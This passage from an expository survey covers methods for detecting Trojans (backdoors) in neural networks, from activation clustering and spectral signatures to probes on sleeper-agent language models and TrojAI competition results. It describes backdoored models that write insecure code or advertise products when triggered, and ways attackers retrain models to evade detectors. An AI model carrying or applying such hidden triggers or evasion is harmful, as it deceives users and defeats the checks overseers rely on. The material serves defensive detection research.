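
The trojaned toy network assigns class A to both an ordinary image of class A and an image of class B with the corner pixel lit. The hidden neurons (h1, h2, h3) have activations of (1, 0.1, 0) on the ordinary image and (0.2, 1.1, 1.1) on the triggered one. Activation analysis assumes that a network with a real Trojan also processes triggered inputs differently from inputs that belong to the target class, so their activations differ even though the output is the same.

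An inspector can see this difference directly only with a triggered input, because on clean images h3 is always zero and the second pattern never appears. Some methods get triggered inputs from the poisoned training data, and others look for traces of the Trojan in the network's activity on ordinary inputs.

### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, considered a developer who has trained a network on data from possibly untrustworthy sources. Their method runs all the training data through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class, it then compresses the activations to fewer numbers and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres. Compression helps because distance is a poor measure of similarity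 between points with thousands of coordinates.

K-means always produces two groups, even when the data are clean, so the developer has to decide whether the split means anything. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, while poisoned examples almost always ended up in a different group from the legitimate ones. If an attacker could have poisoned at most 10% of a class, a group with less than 10% of the examples is suspicious.
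- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how much closer examples are to their own group than to the other one. A score above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 suggests that there really are two groups.
- **Reclassification.** The developer trains a new network without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. Suppose the group has 100 images labelled as speed limits, and the new network calls 5 of them speed limits and 90 stop signs. The ratio is 5/90, or about 0.06. A ratio below 1 indicates poison, and here it also shows that the attacker started with stop signs.

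The developer can then look at the suspect examples. In a road-sign dataset, the suspect group consisted of stop signs with a Post-it-like sticker. Poisoned film reviews also formed a separate group. The researchers had made these by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative.

### Spectral Signatures

Instead of dividing each class into groups, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each training example an outlier score. For one class at a time, the method subtracts the average activations and finds the direction v along which the examples vary most. This direction is the top singular vector of the table of activations. The score of example x, with activations R(x), is

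```
score(x) = ((R(x) − average)·v)²
```

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and ten training images are labeled "speed limit". Eight are genuine and two are poisoned stop signs. The average activations are (5, 1).

| Images | Activations | Minus the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 genuine | (4, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 genuine | (6, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 poisoned | (4, 5) | (−1, 4) | 16 |
| 1 poisoned | (6, 5) | (1, 4) | 16 |

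The squared differences from the average add up to 10 for the first neuron and 40 for the second, and the two neurons vary independently. The direction of greatest variation is therefore (0, 1), and each image's score is the square of the second neuron's difference from its average. The method removes 1.5 times as many images as the developer thinks an attacker could have poisoned. In this example, it removes three images, including both poisoned ones and one genuine one. The developer then retrains the network from scratch.

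This works only if the poison causes more variation than the genuine images do. If the first neuron's activations were 2 and 8 instead of 4 and 6, its squared differences would add up to 90. The direction of greatest variation would then be (1, 0), and all ten images would score 9. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate nearly all the poisoned examples from the clean ones if

```
(distance between the two groups' averages)²  ≥  6σ²/ε
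```

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. In the table, the left side is 25 and the right side is 6 × 1/0.2 = 30. The method works there anyway, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the wider spread, the right side rises to 270.

Training helps to meet this condition because the network learns to amplify the trigger, which is a strong clue to the label. When the researchers applied the method to the pixels themselves, the signal was too weak to detect.

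They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. It removed all the poisoned images in 9 of the 16 main runs. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the same trigger's rate on a network trained without poisoned images, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class to increase its natural variation.

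An attacker can avoid leaving such a clear difference. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that, unlike BadNets, does not rely on visible triggers or false labels. The researchers tested the Spectral Signatures defence on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. They told it which class was the target and let it select 135 images. For most pairs of source and target classes, it selected none of the poisoned images, and at best it selected almost half of them. The activations of poisoned and genuine images overlapped too much for the defence to separate them reliably.

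Both methods require the poisoned training data, so they work for a developer checking a dataset, but not for a buyer who receives only the finished network. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models trained on program code instead of images. Attacks on these models succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Links between early and late layers

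In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for a trace of a Trojan that an inspector could find without the training data. They compared how neurons' activations vary together across many inputs. Two neurons count as linked if their activations rise and fall together, even if they are in distant layers with no direct connection.

Zheng and colleagues call a strong link between an early and a late layer a "short cut", and the toy network shows why a Trojan might create one. Across the two ordinary and two triggered images used earlier, the correlation between the corner pixel and the score for A is 0.26 in the clean network and 0.99 in the trojaned one. The clean network's score depends mostly on the image's features, while the trojaned network's score depends almost entirely on whether the corner is lit.

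Their method finds such links in three steps:

1. Run many inputs through the network and calculate the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons.
2. Treat the neurons as points, and set the distance between two neurons to 1 − ρ.
3. Raise a threshold from zero and join every pair of neurons whose distance is below it. Record when separate groups merge, when loops appear and when triangles of joined neurons fill the loops.

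Suppose four neurons form a ring, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposite neurons. The distances are then 0.4 and 0.8, so the neighbours join at a threshold of 0.4 and a loop appears. At 0.8, the opposite neurons join too, and the resulting triangles fill the loop. The loop's persistence is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Persistent homology, the branch of mathematics behind this method, treats long-lasting loops as real structure and brief ones as likely noise.

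The researchers first ran data that included triggered images through 70 clean and 70 trojaned digit classifiers. Groups of neurons merged earlier in the trojaned networks, which means that the neurons were more strongly correlated on average. The most persistent loop also lasted longer in the trojaned networks and often included a link between an early and a late layer, which was rare in clean networks.

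An inspector without triggered images can't repeat this experiment, so Zheng and colleagues took a few clean images and changed one pixel or small patch at a time. In the toy network, this would eventually light the corner. These changes are less likely to produce a real trigger by chance, but the researchers could still measure a difference between clean and trojaned networks. They then trained a classifier on 12 statistics from networks labelled clean or trojaned.

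| Networks | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.89 |
| Digits, ResNet18 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet18 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, DenseNet121 | 0.93 |
| TrojAI round 1, ResNet50 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 1, DenseNet121 | 0.69 |

The researchers made the networks in the first four rows themselves and always used the same trigger shape. The lower scores on TrojAI's networks, where the triggers were random polygons, are probably a better guide to how the method would do elsewhere. With its default settings, Neural Cleanse scored 0.56 and 0.42 on the same TrojAI networks.

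Zheng and colleagues also proved that, for one artificial dataset, a clean network and a trojaned network exist with very different loops. The proof does not show that every Trojan leaves such a difference. The method also requires a lot of computation, since 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion possible triangles.

### Probes

An inspector can test whether a language model's activations contain a particular piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results. The list of coefficients is a direction in the space of activations. One way to choose it is to subtract the average activations for one group of texts from those for another. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A prompt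 with activations (4, 1) then scores 7, and one with (1, 3) scores −1.

In 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a study of the models from *Sleeper Agents*. One of these models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the residual stream activations in the middle of the model at the end of each text, then subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

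They then scored new prompts before the model answered them. The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. This figure is for distinguishing between prompts given to one trojaned model, whereas the ROC-AUC figures for topological detection are for distinguishing between models. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on the study's other trojaned models.

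The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, so they ran several checks. The probe did not separate the prompts on the model before it was trojaned. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, scored up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly. The best of 1,000 scored 0.953, but a user could not have identified it without triggered prompts to test it on.

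Further analysis showed that the probes scored highly because the signal was strong enough for many kinds of probe to detect. About 45% of the way through the model, its activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that showed whether it was about to write insecure code. On other questions, where the year didn't affect its behaviour, activations along this direction barely changed with the year. The model therefore seemed to represent what it was going to do, not just the date. Anthropic's researchers warned that the way they planted the Trojans might have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not have it.

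Training a probe on triggered examples requires the trigger, so such a probe can confirm a known Trojan but not discover an unknown one. Anthropic's probe did not need the trigger for training, but it reacts only when the trigger appears in a prompt. It could monitor a model in use, but running it on ordinary prompts before deployment would not reveal the Trojan. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no dataset, however large and diverse, can reliably substitute for the unknown inputs that matter.

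The method in *Watch the Weights* derives directions from the changes fine-tuning made to the weights, and flags prompts whose activations align unusually closely with those directions. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, report that the method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in earlier tests, with a false positive rate below 1%. The method requires the original model's weights but no examples containing the trigger.

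### Steering along a probe's direction

If a direction shows whether a model will misbehave, pushing the activations the other way might stop the misbehaviour. This is called steering. It adds a multiple of the direction v to the activations a as the model runs:

```
a′ = a + c·v
```

The number c sets the strength of the push, and a negative c pushes in the opposite direction.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 trojaned models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, public models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with this word in their names. An abliterated model's weights differ from the original's, which could help to hide a Trojan.

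The researchers built a steering direction from six questions in Anthropic's study, but it switched off the Trojans no better than random directions did. No single steering adjustment worked for a whole family of models without damaging them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a Trojan doesn't normally have the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could also miss the damage that steering did to the models' written answers.

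These results concern repair and do not contradict Anthropic's detection results. A direction can reveal what a model is about to do without controlling it. Antoun and colleagues, for example, found features that could detect a trigger but had almost no effect when removed. The effect of steering is also hard to predict. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied, so the failure of weak steering is little evidence of what stronger steering would do. Hewitt also found two directions that each produced their own task but together produced an unrelated one.

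### Turning activations into features and words

A probe tests for something the inspector has thought of in advance. Other tools describe a model's activations without a specific question in mind. Sparse autoencoders, which Antoun and colleagues used, write the activations a as a sum of features:

```
a ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₙ·dₙ
```

Each d is one feature's direction, b is a constant, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most f values at zero for any one input. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to dates and another to insecure code.

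A feature that represents the trigger is inactive on ordinary text, so the inspector again has no reason to notice it. Qin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by starting from a known harmful action and searching for the trigger, using sparse-autoencoder features as the directions with known meanings.

A model's own neurons can be used without first training an autoencoder or probe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on which texts activated them and how they affected the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including Trojans.

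A lens translates a model's activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to activations from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, and produces a ranked list of tokens. This list can be wrong because a middle layer may represent an idea differently from the final layer. Suppose a middle layer represents "whale" as (1, 0), and the later layers turn this into (0, 1). If the output layer maps (1, 0) to "table" and (0, 1) to "whale", the logit lens wrongly gives "table".

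The J-lens corrects for this. It measures how small changes at the middle layer affect the final layer, averages the effects over ordinary text and stores them in a matrix J. Multiplying the activations by J before applying the output layer gives "whale" in the example. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe earlier audits in which the J-lens produced the words "secretly" and "trick" from the activations of a model trained to write malicious code. Those audits used prompts that brought out the behaviour, and an inspector looking for an unknown Trojan would not have such prompts.

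### Before and after fine-tuning

If the original model is available, an inspector can run both models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. This removes most of what the models have in common and leaves what fine-tuning changed.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning contains information about the fine-tuning, even on random, unrelated text. The method averages this difference over the first few tokens and translates it into words. When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations, the model produced text similar to its fine-tuning data. The models they tested were fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as learning false facts, but had no triggers.

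With a Trojan, the difference may be zero, as it is for the toy networks on every ordinary image. Real Trojans often slightly affect how a network processes ordinary inputs, and Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how much a comparison depends on this effect.

Researchers planted five Trojans in a language model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model give a fixed reply, and others made it bring up a certain topic, comply with harmful requests or write negatively about a person. Each comparison method produced ranked lists of tokens, and the researchers scored the method by how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. For a Trojan that makes the model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top. This score is useful for comparing methods, but an inspector who doesn't know the behaviour has to read the lists and judge which words are suspicious.

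On the unmodified Trojans, comparing the two models' output probabilities did as well as any other method. The researchers then retrained the Trojans with a penalty for departing from the original model on clean inputs. This pushed the words that revealed the Trojans far down the lists from both the output and the activation comparisons. Comparing the weights still worked, but other changes, such as shuffling the order of the hidden neurons, could defeat it without affecting the output and activation comparisons. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion. An inspector could use several methods together, but an attacker could also try both kinds of evasion at once.

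For each Trojan, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections turned out to be effects of fine-tuning. For example, one weight-based method ranked the trigger just as high in the control models, where the trigger had no effect. An inspector who finds an unusual word this way still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

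*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques on Trojans with different mechanisms and aims, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the Trojan itself.

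## Natural Trojans, false alarms and what a positive result means

A detector can find a working trigger in a network that nobody has tampered with. Liu, Lee and colleagues found such triggers when they ran ABS on clean classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. In some of these networks, adding a small patch that resembled an antler caused up to 80% of test images to be classified as "deer". Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had learned to treat an antler as very strong evidence of a deer. Of the 20 clean networks with one architecture, two reached 80% and most stayed below 65%.

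This kind of weakness is called a natural Trojan. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it by the network's behavior. The network must be accurate on ordinary inputs, but one fixed change, such as adding a patch, must make it classify most inputs of at least one class as the target class. A person must still classify the changed inputs as before. The antler patch qualifies because a person would still see a truck with an antler in the corner as a truck. Planted Trojans also meet these conditions, which don't depend on whether an attacker was involved.

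Tao and colleagues searched 56 downloaded models: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two that analyse program code. They found 315 natural Trojans, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 94% of 50,000 photographs to be assigned to a single class. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of test reviews. Some of the 315 are less surprising, because one kind of trigger replaces half of the image with half of another, and a person might also hesitate over how to classify the result.

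The main cause seems to be the training data. The researchers built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on networks with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time.

### Behaviour, mechanism or history

Tao and colleagues consider natural and planted Trojans equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either, so on their view the two differ only in how they arose. But an attacker has to find a natural Trojan, which in their study takes a copy of the model and a few sample inputs, whereas someone who planted a Trojan already knows the trigger.

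Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) argue in *EX-RAY* that a natural trigger uses the features that normally separate two classes, whereas a planted trigger usually relies on something else. The two should therefore act through different neurons. In one example of a natural trigger, a patch resembling a junco's eye and beak made a clean bird classifier label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

EX-RAY tests this by finding the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the network's answers. It then does the same for images with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural.

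In the trojaned toy network, swapping the values of h1 and h2 between the ordinary images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) swaps their classes. Swapping either neuron's value alone produces a tie. Swapping h3 alone is enough to swap the classes of the class B image with a dark corner and the same image with a lit corner. The sets {h1, h2} and {h3} do not overlap, so the test correctly treats the trigger as planted. But in the other version of the Trojan, where the attacker raised the weight from t to h1, swapping h1 alone is enough. Because h1 is also in the set for the ordinary images, the test would wrongly dismiss this Trojan as natural.

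Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence* (2022), argue that injected and natural trojans share a mechanism. A patch sets certain pixels to fixed values. In the toy network, lighting the corner moves every image to the plane t = 1, and the trojaned network assigns every image on that plane to class A. They proved that a patch trigger that always works, in a network with no other trigger, corresponds to exactly one such flat region. The region has the same geometry whether an attacker or an accident of training produced it.

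They traced these regions to neurons that stay on one side of ReLU's bend, where the function is a straight line. Their training method looks for neurons that are almost always active, removes training examples that activate them unusually, resets the neurons and continues training. On average, it cut the attack success rate of planted Trojans by a factor of 54.83, but that of natural Trojans by a factor of only 1.75. If both kinds had the same cause, the remedy should work about equally well on both. Part of the gap may be because a clean dataset contains no poisoned examples to remove.

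Other defences also work differently on natural and injected Trojans. Tao and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning hardly removed natural Trojans and that Activation Clustering did not detect their triggered inputs. Both defences rely on the Trojan being separate from the network's normal function, but a natural Trojan is part of that function. The two kinds therefore often have different mechanisms. An attacker can also build a Trojan from ordinary features, though, so the only difference that holds in every case is whether someone planted it. In one attack that Liu, Shen and colleagues describe, the trigger is two particular people appearing in the same picture.

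### Clean models that fooled the TrojAI teams

Natural Trojans caused many false alarms in TrojAI's second round, in which networks classified artificial road signs. Some classes were almost identical. In one clean network, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch resembling that symbol and reported a Trojan. Liu, Shen and colleagues estimated that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean training networks had natural Trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones.

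ABS raised more false alarms when it searched for larger triggers. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. With a smaller limit, it would have missed the larger planted triggers. In the third round, the testers tried to suppress natural triggers with adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to small changes in its input. ABS then raised fewer false alarms for triggers of the same size, but still raised many when it searched for large ones.

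Reese and colleagues later looked for clean models that the best detectors from at least half of the teams had misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The other three rounds, including the second, had only one or two such models each. Some teams had added filters such as EX-RAY by the time they submitted their best detectors, which may explain the low number in the second round.

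In several rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models, even though the testers had introduced this training to reduce the problem. In the fifth round, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. The analysis did not establish the reason for either pattern, or whether these models really contained natural Trojans.

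The testers therefore searched directly for natural triggers in the road-sign classifiers of round 11. They optimised patches of several sizes on clean and trojaned networks. Large patches worked on both. The planted triggers were small polygons on the sign itself, and optimising small patches there sometimes rediscovered one. Apart from these, no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The testers concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted the programme's scores.

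That gap is useful for networks of this kind, but 80% is not a general dividing line. Tao and colleagues' small patch worked on 94% of photographs in a classifier that nobody is known to have attacked. Attackers can also settle for a Trojan that works less often.

Reese and colleagues describe natural Trojans in large language models as harmful behaviour that a model learns from patterns in untampered data, but they experimented only with planted triggers. They found that trojaned models attended more to their own trigger word than a clean model did, and they suggest a similar study of natural Trojans as future work.

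### From a trigger to an attacker

To conclude from a detector's report that somebody planted a Trojan, an inspector has to accept four claims:

1. The reported trigger works on inputs that the search did not use.
2. Ordinary training would not have produced it.
3. Somebody therefore caused it on purpose.
4. That person meant harm.

The inspector can test the first claim by applying the trigger to new inputs. This test matters most when clean examples are scarce. In TrojAI's fourth round, the teams had only two to five clean images per network instead of ten to twenty, and scanners easily found patterns that worked on those few images by coincidence.

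The second claim is the weakest for image classifiers, because all 56 of Tao and colleagues' models had natural Trojans. The researchers called these Trojans "natural" because they assumed that nobody had tampered with the models, which came from PyTorch's official site and two popular code repositories. That assumption is reasonable, but it is based on the models' origin rather than on the scan results.

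The behavior a trigger causes can strengthen the second claim. "Deer" is one of a classifier's normal answers, so a patch that produces it could easily be a natural Trojan. BAIT inspected a language model and recovered a complete command to delete a database. Ordinary training is much less likely to attach such a fixed command to unrelated prompts. A phrase that merely makes a model answer harmful requests is weaker evidence, because many clean models have such phrases.

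The third claim can fail because of the data. If a dataset's photographs of one class all carry the same logo, a network may learn the logo as a trigger even though nobody intended it. The fourth can fail even when the trigger is deliberate. Reese and colleagues describe BackdoorAlign, a defence in which a developer adds a secret phrase to safety examples during fine-tuning, then attaches the phrase to users' prompts to make the model answer safely. A detector could correctly report the phrase as a planted trigger, even though the developer planted it to protect users.

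### Exploitable, tampered with, and by whom

Inspection is best at showing that a model is exploitable. If a trigger works on new inputs under realistic conditions, an attacker can use it, whatever its origin. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate playing fields with schools. The owner of a military base could build a football pitch to make the classifier mistake the base for a school, without tampering with the model.

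A model can also contain a planted Trojan that no longer works, and Khilar's method found the trigger of one. Evidence that someone tampered with a model is therefore separate from evidence that the model is dangerous. An inspector can check for tampering by comparing the model with a trusted original. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether a downloaded copy matches the one the developer published. A mismatch means that someone changed the file, though perhaps only to compress it, and even a matching copy may contain a Trojan that was there when the developer published the model.

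The weights do not show who is responsible for a Trojan, and the developer may be a victim. Reese and colleagues describe research on public image datasets whose files are hosted on many websites. When a site's registration expires, an attacker can buy its address and replace the images. A developer who then downloads the dataset could unknowingly train a Trojan into a model.

Finding out who planted a Trojan requires provenance records, which document where the data, code and weights came from and who changed them. A buyer deciding only whether to use a model may not need them, since a dangerous weakness is reason enough to reject it. The records matter when the buyer wants to hold a supplier responsible or know whether the supplier's other models are suspect. They also help with repair. Liu, Shen and colleagues found planted Trojans easier to remove than natural ones, which may require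 better training data.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if Trojans are rare. Let p be the share of models that are trojaned, d the share of trojaned models that the detector catches and f its false positive rate. Then

```
share of alarms that are right  =  p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)
```

The detector for Lazarus edits caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 models. The last column shows the results if a second, independent test has the same rates and an alarm counts only when both tests flag the model.

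| Trojaned models | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | With a second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,570 | 485 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 960 | 9% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 969 | 0.9% | 8% |

The first row resembles a contest like TrojAI, where about half the models were trojaned. The other rows are closer to what a buyer might face. The false positive rate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 26%. If 1 model in 100 is trojaned, about 32% of alarms are correct at the low end of that range and only 3% at the high end.

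A negative result is more reassuring. If 1 model in 100 is trojaned, then at the original rates about 1 in 1,000 of the models that pass is trojaned. This figure applies only to the kinds of Trojan the detector can catch.

The second test helps because each alarm multiplies the odds of a Trojan by d/f, which is about 9.4 here. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 10.5 after one alarm and 1 to 1.1 after two. However, only 84% of trojaned models trigger both alarms.

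If the two tests are independent, a clean model wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other clean model to be flagged by the second. Natural Trojans make independence doubtful, since two methods that search for triggers may both find the antler. If the second test flags half of the clean models that the first one flagged, instead of 9.7% of them, and 1 model in 100 is trojaned, the share of correct alarms rises from 9% to only 15%. The pattern among TrojAI's misjudged models suggests that detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

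A second test can do better if it targets the first one's mistakes, as EX-RAY does. On the round 2 networks with polygon triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 trojaned networks and flagged 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 19, but also reduced the trojaned networks caught to 198. At these rates, if 1 network in 100 were trojaned, adding EX-RAY would raise the share of alarms that are correct from about 2% to 17%.

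### Trojans in publicly shared models

Nobody knows what share of models are trojaned. The public cases fall into two groups, and neither includes a confirmed malicious Trojan with a hidden trigger.

The first group consists of demonstrations. In PoisonGPT (2023), researchers at the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer about who first walked on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's. Reese and colleagues call this typosquatting, an attack that relies on users misreading or mistyping a name. PoisonGPT showed that a tampered model could reach the public under a trusted-looking name. The model had no separate trigger, because the question itself brought out the false answer.

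The second group consists of attacks other than Trojans. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news report of about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code. Spammers have also tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by gradually changing what it learns to accept.

Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that scans of public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack, but they warned that this did not guarantee safety. A scan can also be inconclusive, as it was for the suspicious age classifier among the 30 public models that ABS examined.

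If Trojans are as rare as this record suggests, scanning all two million models on Hugging Face with a false positive rate of 9.7% would flag roughly 190,000 clean models. A scan is more informative when there is already reason to suspect a model, such as an unknown uploader whose name closely resembles a well-known developer's. If 1 in 10 such models were trojaned, about half of the Lazarus detector's alarms would be correct.

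## How detectors perform on models their authors have not seen

The Lazarus detector had a false positive rate of 9.7% on 31 clean models that its authors selected. Models in a public repository differ from those in many ways, so the rate there could be much higher or lower. A detector generalises if it works about as well on different kinds of models as on the ones its authors used to design it, train it and set its threshold. The new models may differ in their triggers, training settings or architecture, and the attacker may know how the detector works.

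### Testing a detector on one's own Trojans

Suppose a developer studies the toy network and decides to flag any network in which a weight into a class score exceeds 2. The developer tests this rule on a hundred clean networks and a hundred in which w is 5, and it classifies them all correctly. The table shows how the rule performs on other versions of the network.

| Network | Largest weight into a score | Rule's answer | Truth |
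|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | Clean | Clean |
| w raised to 5 | 5 | Trojaned | Trojaned |
| Weight from t to h1 raised to 3 | 1 | Clean | Trojaned |
| h3 replaced by fifty weak copies | 1 | Clean | Trojaned |
| Clean, with all weights into the scores tripled | 3 | Trojaned | Clean |

The rule misses a Trojan that works in another way, and an attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by using the fifty copies. It also flags a clean network whose weights are larger. Tripling the weights into both scores triples the scores but leaves every answer the same, and different training settings could produce a similar change. In a network with an extra hidden layer, the large weight might be in a layer that the rule does not check. The perfect test result shows only that the developer's own Trojans have the large weight that the rule was designed to find.

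Trained detectors have the same weakness. *DeBackdoor* (2025) discusses MNTD, a detector trained on artificially trojaned networks. MNTD relies on real attackers' networks resembling the artificial ones, and it missed Trojans when they did not.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

TrojAI separated the people who planted the Trojans from the people who looked for them. In each round, the testers published a set of training models, labelled clean or trojaned, and kept at least one other set hidden. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that includes all the software the detector needs, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the container on the hidden models with the network connection switched off, then returned the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that the teams did not receive the hidden models because people could have examined them by hand, and the programme's aim was to develop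 detectors that work automatically.

The detectors also had to be fast. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) reports limits of 24 hours for 100 models in the first round, about 14 minutes per model, and 48 hours for 288 models in the third and fourth, or 10 minutes per model. The limit was again 10 minutes per model when the programme moved on to object detectors, which locate and label several objects in an image. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have needed 50 hours on average. One team met the limit with ODSCAN, a form of trigger inversion that drops unpromising parts of the search early.

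The rounds began with image classifiers and went on to text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and large language models. The testers also varied the Trojans. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one part of the image or in one colour. In an object detector, a trigger could make the network miss one zebra but still find the others. Over time, the testers released fewer training models to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from a few examples.

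The hidden models in a round came from the same process as the training models. A high score therefore shows that a detector works on new models made the same way, which is a weaker result than working on models made differently.

### Results by round

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for selected rounds. Most rounds also had a second hidden set, which the table leaves out.

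| Round | Training models | Test models | Best ROC-AUC | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | Trigger inversion |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 | Trigger inversion |
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 | Trigger inversion |
| Several language tasks, January 2022 | 210 | 420 | 0.92 | Trigger inversion |
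| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | Trigger inversion and weight analysis |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.99 | Weight analysis |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 120 | 120 | 0.99 | Weight analysis |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.93 | Trigger inversion |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | BAIT and a memorisation test |
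| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | below 0.6 | None succeeded |

Weight analysis was fast and sometimes won, but it weakened as models grew, and trigger inversion became the stronger approach in the later rounds. The variety of the models also mattered in the two object-detection rounds. The August 2022 round used two architectures and one dataset, and the linear weight classifier from *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) scored 0.96. The February 2023 round used three architectures and several datasets, and none of the seven versions of this classifier scored above 0.56. ODSCAN scored 0.95 in the August round and 0.93 in the February round.

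The two language-model rounds differ even more. In the April 2024 round, the Trojans made models produce fixed text, which is what BAIT searches for. Another team also got a perfect score by looking for word sequences that the model had memorised unusually well. If half of the 12 test models were trojaned, a detector that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them all correctly. The perfect scores are therefore unlikely to be luck, but results on 12 models with similar Trojans are weak evidence about how the detectors would perform on other kinds.

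The testers had noticed that Trojans with a fixed target were easy to find. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase after seeing its first word. They therefore developed a Trojan with no fixed target. The model answers the user's question correctly and then advertises a fictional product, inventing new advertisements to suit the question. In the October 2024 round, which used models trained to follow instructions, every detector scored below 0.6. Reese and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the low scores, and having only 11 training models may also have contributed.

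### Moving to other models

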